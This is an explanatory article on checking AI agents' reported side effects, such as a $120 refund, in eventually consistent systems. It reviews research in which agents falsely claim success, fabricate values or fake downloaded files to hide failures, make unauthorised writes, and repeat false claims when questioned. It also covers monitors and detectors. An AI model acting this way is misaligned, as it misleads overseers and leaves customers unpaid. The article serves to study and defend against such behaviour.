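# Verifying the side effects of AI agent actions in eventually consistent systems

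## Why a delayed effect and an invented one look the same

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, send email and move money. Many of these actions have side effects, which are changes in a system outside the agent, such as a payment, a message or a new record. The overseer is the person or program that then has to judge whether the agent did what it reported.

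The obvious check, looking in the outside system, may not distinguish a delayed effect from an invented one, because many large systems take a while to show a change they have already made. During that delay, an empty result fits both equally well. Most of the difficulty in verifying side effects comes from this ambiguity.

### What a tool call produces

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, each with a name, a purpose and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a refund tool with an order number and an amount. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model doesn't run anything itself. Other code reads the request, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This exchange is a tool call, and the software that carries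 out the calls and returns the results is the harness.

The agent's closing message is also generated text. A model can write "refund issued" after a successful call, a failed one, or no call at all. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, therefore distinguishes the transcript (the full record of messages and tool calls) from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

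A tool call produces a response that the agent sees and an effect in the outside system. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) count a tool as atomic only if the response *r* faithfully reflects how the action *a* changed the state of the world from *S* to *S′*, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. They argue that most agent software assumes tools are atomic, but many real services are not. If a service does the work but its reply gets lost, the agent sees a timeout even though the customer has the money. A service may also complete only part of a compound action and still return a success code.

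The response can also arrive before the effect. When a shop asks the payments company Adyen for a refund, the reply carries the status "received". According to Adyen's *Refund*, the result of the company's own validations arrives later in a webhook, a message that the service sends to the shop's server when something happens. Even after a positive webhook, the card scheme can reject the refund some days later. "Received" is an acknowledgement, a term that covers both "we have accepted your request" and "we have completed it". An agent that mistakes acceptance for completion will report a refund that has not happened yet and may never happen.

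### The main copy and the lagging copy

Suppose a payments service keeps two copies of its records. New records go to the main copy, which periodically sends its latest changes to a second copy, called a replica. The replica handles searches so that they don't slow down the main copy. A refund enters the main copy at noon and reaches the replica twenty seconds later. Anyone who searches the replica five seconds after noon won't find the refund, even though nothing has broken and the money is on its way.

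Those twenty seconds are the visibility lag, the time between a change taking effect and a given read being able to show it. The lag depends on which copy is read. A read of the main copy at five seconds past noon would have found the refund.

Engineers accept such lags in exchange for speed and for a service that keeps working when some of its machines fail. The usual guarantee is eventual consistency. *Eventually Consistent* (2008), an All Things Distributed article on how Amazon builds its large storage systems, defines this to mean that if nobody makes further updates to a record, all reads will eventually return its last value, but it sets no deadline. Stronger guarantees exist, and an overseer should choose which read to use based on them. The article describes the two-copy arrangement as a classical case, in which the lag depends on how often the main copy sends its log of changes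 to the backup. AWS's current documentation page *Consistency* still warns that reads from a replica might miss the latest successful writes, while reads from a primary node return the most up-to-date data in normal operation.

The services that agents use every day behave this way too. *Search*, from the payments company Stripe, advises developers not to search for a charge straight after making it. New data normally becomes searchable in under a minute, but it can take longer during an outage. Stripe recommends its list functions for reading recent writes. *Read consistency*, from the billing service Chargebee, promises that fetching a single record shows every completed write, but warns that a list might not. An overseer who learned to rely on lists at Stripe could therefore get an empty list at Chargebee and wrongly conclude that the write never happened.

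Another delay, the in-flight delay, is the time between sending a request and the service carrying it out. The request takes time to cross the network, and it may then wait in a queue or go through validation. Until the service acts on it, even the main copy has no refund, so the freshest possible read comes back empty. A better read fixes only visibility lag, but an empty search doesn't show which of the two delays caused it.

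### The refund on order 5031

A shop's support desk tells its agent to refund $120 on order 5031 through a payments service. The agent reports "refund issued". An overseer searches the service for refunds on that order and finds none.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. Advani worked with benchmarks, where a program can compare the final state of a simulated world with the required one, so the missing record shows that the refund was never made. The overseer of order 5031 is working with a live service and has only the report and the empty search. At least five different sequences of events could have produced both.

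| What happened | Where the mistake lies | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The refund took effect, but this search cannot show it yet | With an overseer who takes the empty search as proof of failure. The agent's report is true. | Use a read that can see the change, or wait and search again. Do not send another refund. |
| The request is still in flight | With the agent, which reported a result too early, and with any overseer who declares the refund failed | Wait for the service's final answer on that request. Do not send a second, separate one. |
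| The request got lost on the way, or the service rejected it | With the agent. The empty search is accurate. | Find out why, correct the cause and send the refund again. |
| The tool returned "success" although no refund took place | With the tool. The agent passed on what it received. | Repair the tool, send the refund, and look at other refunds that went through the same tool. |
| The agent never made the call | With the agent, whose report has no basis | Send the refund, and check the agent's other reports from the same session. |

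The right-hand column shows why guessing is risky. A refund is the correct action in some rows and the one thing to avoid in others. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes what can go wrong when software has to act while it is unclear whether an earlier action took effect. The software can repeat the action, continue as though it had succeeded, or try to undo it. Any of these could be wrong, depending on whether the earlier action took effect.

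If the overseer repeats the refund and the original went through, the customer may receive $240. The payment services Stripe and Adyen both refuse refunds that add up to more than the original payment. That limit prevents the duplicate if order 5031 cost $120, but not if the order cost $300 and the refund was for one item. There is usually no similar limit on sending a second email or shipment.

If the overseer carries on and no refund took place, the customer goes unpaid and the shop's records show a closed case. Advani worries that this failure is silent, because a confident report leaves everyone believing that the problem is solved, whereas a crash or a refusal attracts attention. Users seem to have the same trouble noticing failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about a range of agent failures, and the ones they rated as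 more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. The survey measured perceptions and covered much more than false reports, but it gives little reason to expect that users will catch the serious cases themselves.

Undoing the action is also a gamble, though less obviously than the other two options. Suppose an overseer decides that a refund was a mistake and charges the customer $120 to reverse it. If the refund request never arrived, the customer has paid back money they never received. Trofimov and Novikov give the opposite example, in which a payment times out and the software refunds it to be safe, although the payment had never gone through.

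The refund on order 5031 has an unknown outcome, meaning that the available evidence does not settle whether the action took effect. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the effect either occurred or did not, and that "unknown" describes only the observer's knowledge. They add that agents have a harder time resolving this uncertainty than ordinary databases do. When a transaction spans several databases and one of them cannot determine the outcome, they run a recovery procedure together that settles it. An outside payments service runs no such procedure with a shop's agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a status query for that particular request. Simply looking at the records is not always enough, for reasons covered in the treatment of retries.

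The phrase "refund issued" adds to the problem because it can mean several things. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a refund can be pending, succeeded, failed, canceled or waiting for the customer to supply bank details. Customers see the credit roughly five to ten business days after the request, and a bank that cannot process a refund may take up to 30 days to return the money. An agent and an overseer can therefore both have the facts about a refund right and still disagree about whether the shop has "issued" it.

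### Three questions instead of one

"Did the agent do it?" runs together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Did the agent send a request, and did the service accept it? The evidence is in the harness's logs and in the service's acknowledgement.
2. Did the effect occur? Only the outside system can settle this, through a read that is able to show the change.
3. Did what the agent knew at the time support its report? The evidence is the transcript up to the moment of the report, and nothing later.

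Whether an agent had evidence for its report is a separate question from whether the report is true. If a faulty tool returned "success", the agent had evidence for reporting a refund that does not exist. An agent can also write "refund issued" after a call times out, with no evidence, when the refund did in fact go through. An overseer who checks only the outside system will pass that report and miss that the agent had no basis for it. The agent will write the same thing after the next timeout, when the refund may not have gone through.

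*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent transcripts, instructs its annotators to judge an action and the later report about it separately when the two occur at different steps. For example, an agent with read-only permission commits one fault if it tries to edit a title. If it receives a permission error and then announces that the title has changed, it commits a second, which the benchmark labels a "state false report". The label also covers an agent that reports success when the tool returned an unknown outcome. This seems right, because after a timeout an agent can accurately report that it sent a refund request and received no answer, but not that the refund was issued.

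Sometimes the agent can see the contrary evidence. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that gave its final answer while its page explicitly showed a pending status. At that step the agent had grounds to report only "pending", so whether the item later went through doesn't affect the answer to the third question.

### Honest error and intent to deceive

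A false success is a report that an action was completed when the outside system shows that it was not, whatever the cause of the error. A fabricated success is a false success in which the agent asserts a result that nothing it received supports. The clearest example among the five histories in the table is the one in which the agent never made the call. If a faulty tool returns "success" and the agent repeats it, the report is a false success but not a fabricated one. It becomes fabricated if the agent adds details that do not appear in the tool's reply, such as a refund reference number.

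Neither definition mentions intent. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) also identify fabrication without considering intent. They gave models a tool that always returned something unusable, such as a garbled string instead of an account balance, and judged each answer against what the tool had returned. A model that answers "The current balance is $4,182.30" has fabricated, because the tool's output contained no such figure. Their tests involve looking up values rather than making changes, but an agent's claim to have issued a refund can be compared with the tool's output in the same way.

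Intent is best left out because behaviour often doesn't reveal it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some embodied agents, which act through a body in a physical or simulated space, reported success after making no progress at all. The paper suggests that the model may have misjudged the situation, or may report success by default to end the task, whatever the evidence shows. The benchmark could not distinguish between these explanations, neither of which is a lie in the ordinary sense. Deliberate deception could also produce exactly the same report.

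For order 5031, it hardly matters whether the agent erred or lied. The customer needs $120 either way, and the same checks establish whether a refund exists. Intent matters more when deciding how much of the evidence the agent may handle. An honest but careless agent can usually fetch its own tool log without harm, but a deceptive one could alter the log or choose a search that it expects to give a favourable result. An overseer does not need to know which kind of agent it is if they get the log directly from the harness and the record directly from the payments service, so that the agent cannot edit either.

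## How far an agent's own report can be trusted

How much effort an overseer should put into checking "refund issued" depends on how often such reports are false. That rate also affects how likely it is that a search finding no refund indicates a false report. Suppose 7% of an agent's success reports are false, and the overseer searches so early that half of all genuine refunds don't show up yet. Out of 1,000 reports, 70 are false and 465 are true but their refunds aren't visible yet, so only about 13% of the empty searches indicate a false report. If the search missed only 1% of genuine refunds, about nine true reports would produce empty searches, along with the 70 false ones, and 88% of empty searches would indicate a false report. Both miss rates are hypothetical, but the 7% comes from tests of agents.

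### How often success reports are false

Advani studied 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The runs cover eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the runs that failed the benchmark's check of the final state, Advani searched the agent's closing message for phrases in which the agent claimed completion ("has been processed") and phrases in which it admitted a problem or handed the customer over to a human. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the message contained a phrase of the first kind and none of the second.

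By this measure, false success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. An overseer who receives a success report does not know whether the run failed, so the share of success reports that are false is more useful. The paper's data include 616 false successes and 8,146 successful runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 success reports were false, or about 7%. The phrase search left another 361 failed runs unclassified, and counting all of them as claims of success would raise the figure to about 11%.

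The same paper covers AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps for email, payments and shopping. Its agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, and Advani excluded them. The other two claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs for which they recorded a status. They wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of those reports were false.

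| Setting | Share of failures reported as successes | Share of success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All of tau2-bench | 36% | about 7% |
| AppWorld, two designs | 76% | about 71% |

The AppWorld figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which failed about three-quarters of the runs in which they left a status. The share of success reports that are false depends on both how often an agent fails and how often it reports a failure as a success. If an agent fails 2% of its tasks and claims success in half of those failures, only about 1% of its success reports are false, even though it misreports at least as large a share of its failures as the airline agents did.

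The 7% also includes some reports that are only partly wrong. If an agent refunds $100 instead of $120 and writes "your refund has been processed", Advani's method counts a false success because the final state doesn't match the task and the agent claims completion. But the customer did get a refund. Reports of changes that never happened must therefore be rarer than 7%, though we can't tell from the labels how much rarer. The labels seem sound, since a human reader agreed with 92 of the 100 false-success labels that Advani rechecked.

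In telecom, unlike in the other two domains, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. A customer who can see that a device still doesn't work is likely to object before the agent closes the case, which may be why the agent admitted failure in 79% of the telecom tasks it failed. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since the benchmark has just one such domain and it produced only 15 false successes.

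The rates also vary widely between models. False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read its reasoning and found that it tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, not checks of whether it had. An overseer therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model holds for another, or that a model that reasons longer reports more accurately.

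### What developers report about newer models

Some of the pre-release tests that developers describe in a model's system card cover false completion claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts misleading statements in final responses on a set of coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions and of verification. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. Another test sets a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable, and checks whether the final message mentions this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol also improved on its predecessor, by a factor of nearly eight on the coding tasks and nearly sixteen on the search test.

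These ratios are good evidence of progress, but they don't show how likely a given report is to be false. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage it. A more representative test replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and used a monitor to check for misbehaviour in the model's final turn. The monitor flagged misbehaviour at the two lower severity levels on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misbehaviour, but these figures also cover several other categories, so the rate of false completion claims alone is unclear.

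Anthropic's models show a similar improvement on one measure. Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it is more willing to lie when a system prompt instructs it to.

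Asking an agent whether it is sure is the easiest way to check a doubtful report, but the agent may repeat a false claim. The GPT-6 Astra card describes tests that Apollo Research, an outside group, ran for OpenAI. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human. Apollo also warned against reading much into the low rate, because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

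### Tool failures that look like successes

In two experiments, researchers broke agents' tools on purpose to find out when agents report falsely. Sethi and colleagues used tools that always returned something unusable, and varied whether the tool's reply indicated the problem. In their main test, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions and told it in the prompt to base each answer on the value the tool returned. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or declined to give one for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy.

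Overall, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest, but the rate depended almost entirely on the status in the tool's reply. When the status was "error", after a server fault or a timeout, none of the answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate ranged from 3.5% for replies that broke off before the value to 45.3% for replies with "[REDACTED]" in its place. The 45.3% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes answers that gave the placeholder as the account balance, which most customers would notice.

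In one condition, which resembles a premature read-back, the tool returned "ok" with no data. Of the answers, 8.1% were dishonest, a category that includes reading missing data as zero or "none". An agent that searches for its own refund during the visibility lag gets a similar reply and could wrongly tell the customer that no refund exists.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 multi-step tasks with more realistic tools, including real files, databases and a local web server. The tests included nine kinds of injected fault, such as timeouts, refused permissions and incomplete results. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share that ended in a wrong answer stated as fact ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4 but stated wrong answers as fact more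 than three times as often, at 19.0%.

Incomplete tool results led to false answers most often, in 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. When permission was refused, agents gave false answers in only 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the tasks and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. A misleading partial result led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, and an explicit refusal did so in 16.0%.

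Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. False answers were less common after many failed attempts. Among persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for those that retried at most once. They label all these false answers "fabricated", which is a broader category than fabricated success. It includes, for example, an agent that correctly adds up the rows it received but wrongly assumes that it received them all.

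Both papers mainly test whether agents report correctly on data they have read, so applying the results to payments, messages and other writes is an inference. It seems reasonable, because with both reads and writes the agent has to notice when a reply with a success status doesn't support the claim it is about to make. For example, Adyen's "received" gives no sign of trouble, and the agent has to know that it doesn't mean "refunded". Writes may be even harder to report correctly, because a partial table can contain clues that something is missing, whereas an acknowledgement is often just a status and a reference number.

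### Prompts and code that reduce false reports

For their version of the problem, Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction telling the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer, and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool returned nothing usable. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the tool's output, without giving it a failure status to write, only reduced the rate to 6.54%. They conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering. They also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

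The instruction had a smaller effect when added to other developers' prompts. On one framework, CrewAI, dishonest answers fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on tasks held back for the final test. The benchmark contains only failed tool calls, so it can't measure how often the instruction makes a model write "FAILED" after a successful call. An overseer who believes a false "FAILED" report about a refund may send the money twice.

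Telling agents in general terms to be honest did less. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with no improvement on incomplete results. An agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Reasoning before acting helped more here than it did for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. When the researchers removed it, the rate of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

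They also built a monitor that uses ordinary code to compare the agent's final answer with its tool outputs. It extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in those outputs. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the retrieved rows. When a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also advises the agent after an error appears and checks that the final answer addresses the original question. The full system cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%.

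On incomplete results, however, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. When the agent receives only half a table, its sum matches that half, so the code finds no error. A similar check on refunds would catch an agent that made up a reference number, because the number would not be in the tool's reply, but it would miss a faulty tool that returned "success" and a plausible reference for a refund that did not exist.

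The zero rate for explicit errors suggests changing the tool to make hidden failures visible, which Sethi and colleagues propose but have not tested. A refund tool could return "accepted, not yet completed" when the payments service has only accepted the request. The agent would then no longer have to work out that "ok" was premature.

### When the agent creates the missing evidence

A careless agent could make all of these errors, but some agents go further and fabricate what they were supposed to obtain. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not properly complete because a tool was broken or the necessary information did not exist. They define "upward deception" as a final report that makes the task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

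In one group of tasks, the agent had to download a document that did not exist, save it under a given name and then do further work. Averaged over the models, the agents failed to mention the unsuccessful download in 61% of runs, and in 45% they wrote a fake document and passed it off as the download. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it marked them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest, so it scored zero on the second measure.

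The models all date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks were impossible by design, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current agents do this in ordinary work. The fake files still matter for verification because each one is a real side effect. An overseer who checks only whether a file with the right name exists will find it and approve the task. The same could happen with order 5031 if the agent writes "refund issued" in the shop's ticket system, because anyone who later looks up the ticket will be reading only the agent's claim.

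Instructions to report problems and avoid guessing also helped here, but less than the status line did for Sethi and colleagues. In three models with high concealment rates, the rates fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, also reduced concealment, in one model from 87.5% to 47.5%. A form with a field for a refund reference but no way to record a failure may therefore encourage an agent to make up a reference.

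### Language models as judges of completion

Reading every transcript by hand is slow, so many developers use a second language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating, and Advani converted this output into a score for how suspicious the run looked.

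The paper compares the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Across all judges and prompts, the highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the run without the agent's closing message. Many of the other scores were close to 0.5.

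Giving the judges more information about the task did not help. Advani gave some of the judges the benchmark's specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and the best score was 0.632. A checklist for confirming that all required tool calls had succeeded made no real difference either.

Advani attributes the poor results to confident wording. When judges compared false successes with honest failures, they found the honest failure more suspicious in 70% to 82% of pairs. That is partly reasonable, since an admission of failure is excellent evidence that a run failed, but the judges also took a confident claim as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs with admissions of failure. A developer who used such scores to train an agent would reward it for hiding its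 failures.

Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed the closing message, and it scored 0.605 when it saw only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54, and judges seemed to treat long sequences of calls as a sign of completion.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and a current model might well beat 0.65. But if a faulty tool returns "success" for a refund that never took place, the transcript can be identical to that of a real refund, and then even a perfect reader could not tell the two apart.

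Judges do much better when they have something to compare the report with. In an early version of their monitor, Kaynar and colleagues asked a model whether the agent's answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. When they gave two different judges the correct answer to grade against, the judges agreed on 94% of runs. An overseer who uses a model to check refunds should therefore give it both the agent's report and the payments service's record, and ask whether they match.

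### Cheap detectors

Advani also trained simple classifiers on earlier runs with known outcomes. The classifiers count words and word pairs and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. They take about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, while a judge takes roughly four seconds.

In practice, detectors are useful for choosing which reports to check first. When Advani flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. In a batch of 1,000 success reports with 70 false ones, an overseer would check 100, find about 50 of the false ones and miss the other 20. Flagging 20% of runs would catch 89% of the false successes, but more than two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

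Advani's labelling method could have made the detector's job easier, because a run counted as a false success only if it contained completion phrases, while true successes needed no particular wording. The effect seems small, since training without the closing message lowered AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924 on an easier test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A more serious limit is that the word patterns are specific to a business. A detector trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, a simple version recovered to about 0.8. To get those examples, a shop would first have to establish by other means which of its agent's past reports were false.

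The detector's score of 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful than it looks, because it measures how well the detector separated false claims of success from admitted failures, and an overseer can already do that by reading the status the agent wrote. The patterns behind the score are more informative. In runs that ended in a false claim, the agent often made only read requests, such as listing payment cards or past transactions, before declaring success. For order 5031, an overseer can catch this without a classifier by checking the harness's log, or a receipt signed by the payments service, to see whether the agent ever sent a refund request.

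## Stating the expected effect before the agent acts

If the log shows that the agent sent a refund request, the overseer still has to judge whether the request produced the right refund. That requires a description of the right refund, which the overseer should write before the agent acts, because afterwards it is too easy to accept whatever the result is.

### Writing a condition that can fail

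A postcondition is a condition, fixed before an action, that the outside system must meet afterwards. The term comes from program verification, where any input that satisfies a precondition P should lead to an output that satisfies a postcondition Q (*StateMirror*, 2026). Mansoor and colleagues apply the idea to tool calls. Their postcondition C(S′) equals 1 when all the expected effects are fully and correctly present in S′, the state after the action, and 0 otherwise.

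Some postconditions check only the tool's reply, not the outside system. *ToolGate* (2026), a framework for checking tool calls, gives the example of a weather lookup whose postcondition requires the reply to contain a temperature, a description and a humidity value. This makes sense for a lookup, since the agent only needs the reply. For a refund, however, a reply with every required field only acknowledges the request and doesn't confirm that the refund happened.

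"A refund exists for order 5031" does describe the outside system, but it is too weak. It would be true even if the agent refunded $12 instead of $120, or refunded $120 twice. It would also be true if the shop refunded the customer $20 last week for a late delivery, or if a colleague made a refund by hand while the agent's request was failing. Mansoor and colleagues similarly warn that if a check tests only whether an invoice's row exists, it will pass even when the service hasn't filled in the required fields.

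A postcondition can easily omit a required effect. One task in the paper requires the agent to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, but the printed postcondition covers only the status and the activation date. A customer with two welcome messages would satisfy it. In the tests with the most faults, the agent that checked before retrying scored 100% on this task, although 20% of its runs contained a duplicate side effect.

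For order 5031, a full condition has six clauses, and C is 1 only if all of them hold.

| Clause | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Exactly one refund carries the reference "refund-5031-a7" | No refund, a repeated one, an earlier one or a colleague's |
| It belongs to the payment for order 5031 | A refund to another customer |
| Its amount is 120.00 | A partial or excessive refund |
| Its currency is US dollars | 120 of something else |
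| Its status is "pending" or "succeeded" | A refund that the service rejected or canceled |
| Total refunds on the order are $120 higher than before | A second refund sent without the reference |

The reference ties the refund to this task. The harness generates it and puts it in a request field that the service stores with the refund and returns when someone looks up the refund. Without the reference, a colleague's $120 refund made in the same minute would satisfy the next four clauses. The refund number in the service's reply could serve the same purpose, but the agent doesn't have that number after a timeout, which is when the overseer most needs it. If the harness repeats the request, it should use the same reference, so that a duplicate can be identified by finding two refunds with that reference.

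The status clause depends on what the shop has promised. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from failures, distinguishes between sending a request, the lasting change the service makes, and the business result the task demands. A condition that accepts "pending" tests for the lasting change. If the agent tells the customer that the money has arrived, the condition must require more than a pending record.

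### The state before the refund

The last clause in the table compares the later state S′ with the earlier state S, so the overseer needs a snapshot, a record of the relevant state taken just before the action. For order 5031, the snapshot lists the existing refunds with their numbers and amounts. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) includes a similar read in its definition of safe behaviour, which requires the agent to have read the state that a write changes before making that write.

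The snapshot may show that the agent shouldn't act, for instance because a colleague has already refunded the item. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) therefore scores whether the world reached the requested state separately from whether the agent followed the task's rules. An agent that correctly declines to send a refund passes only the second test.

Comparing two snapshots shows that something changed but not who changed it. If a colleague refunds $30 for another item between the snapshot and the check, the total rises by $150 instead of $120, and the last clause fails even though the agent did its job. A shop can prevent this by briefly locking its own database, but it can't lock a payments company's. When the total is unexpected, the overseer should therefore check the individual refunds and their references before anyone blames the agent. Totals can also hide changes. If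 the agent refunds $120 to the wrong card, reverses it and then refunds the right one, the total looks correct, and only a list of individual events shows what happened. If the first snapshot comes from a lagging copy, it may miss an old refund that then looks new in the second.

### True, false and unknown

Because an overseer can't always find out whether C is 1 or 0, Mansoor and colleagues let a check return "true", "false" or "unknown". The check only reads data, so repeating it after an "unknown" can't cause another refund.

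The evidence needed for each answer differs from clause to clause. One reliable read that shows a refund with the right reference proves that the refund exists. To prove that there is exactly one, or none, the overseer needs a read that would show every refund with that reference. A contradiction is easier to establish. If the refund with this reference is for $100, the condition is false, whatever else the overseer can't see. "False" is also justified when the service gives a final rejection, or when a read that shows every completed write finds no refund and no request is still in flight. An empty result from a copy that may lag justifies only "unknown", as does a read that times out or lacks permission. The answer for the whole condition is "false" if any clause is false, "true" if all six are true, and "unknown" otherwise.

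Software often wrongly reports a broken check as a failed one. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe this happening in their own study of tests for agent-written programs. Their harness ran some tests without the arguments they needed, so those tests failed on every program, including correct ones. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they first counted as invalid. In one arrangement, an automatic release gate blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases, and the number fell to 8 once the tests ran properly. They conclude that a harness should reject evidence it can't execute instead of reporting a failure.

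### Changes nobody asked for

All six clauses can hold even if the agent has also done something else, such as cancelling the rest of the order. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task has a goal condition describing the result the user wants, and a separate set of writes the user has authorised. Any successful write outside that set counts as a violation, apart from a few bookkeeping changes. In one example, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket.

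Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% contained an unauthorised write. Among runs that met the goal, the figure was 12.8%, but this includes deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked a question and the benchmark automatically counted the goal as met. Without those tasks it was 4.1%, which is a better guide to how often checking only the goal would miss an unauthorised write. Among models that completed similar shares of tasks, the share of all runs with an unauthorised write ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

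This benchmark examines what the agent wrote, but the system that receives the write can also make changes that nobody requested. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform for running company IT, with more than 4,000 business rules. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. One rule lowers the security clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, and another then removes equipment that exceeds the lower clearance. The agent sees only successful replies. When the researchers gave agents an audit log with the old and new value of every changed field, success on long tasks rose up to sevenfold. They add that such logs are slow and expensive, and often require extra access rights.

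Unrequested changes may also appear after the requested one. According to *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026), a ServiceNow rule can run before a write, after it, or in the background. A read that shows the requested change may be too early to show the changes it triggers, so checking for unrequested changes may require a second, later read.

### EffectMatch: comparing approved and observed changes

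*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch, in which the application lists every change it approves and anything else counts as a mismatch. Listing forbidden changes instead doesn't work, because nobody can think of them all. The approved changes form a multiset A, and the observed changes form a multiset E. Repeats count in a multiset, so two identical refunds are not equal to one.

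Their main example is an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid in a database. The database contains a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when data changes, and this one also inserts a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch handles the update as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, the application fixes A. It contains one change: the status of invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid".
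2. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If someone blocks the vendor in the meantime, the approval lapses, and no one can use it twice.
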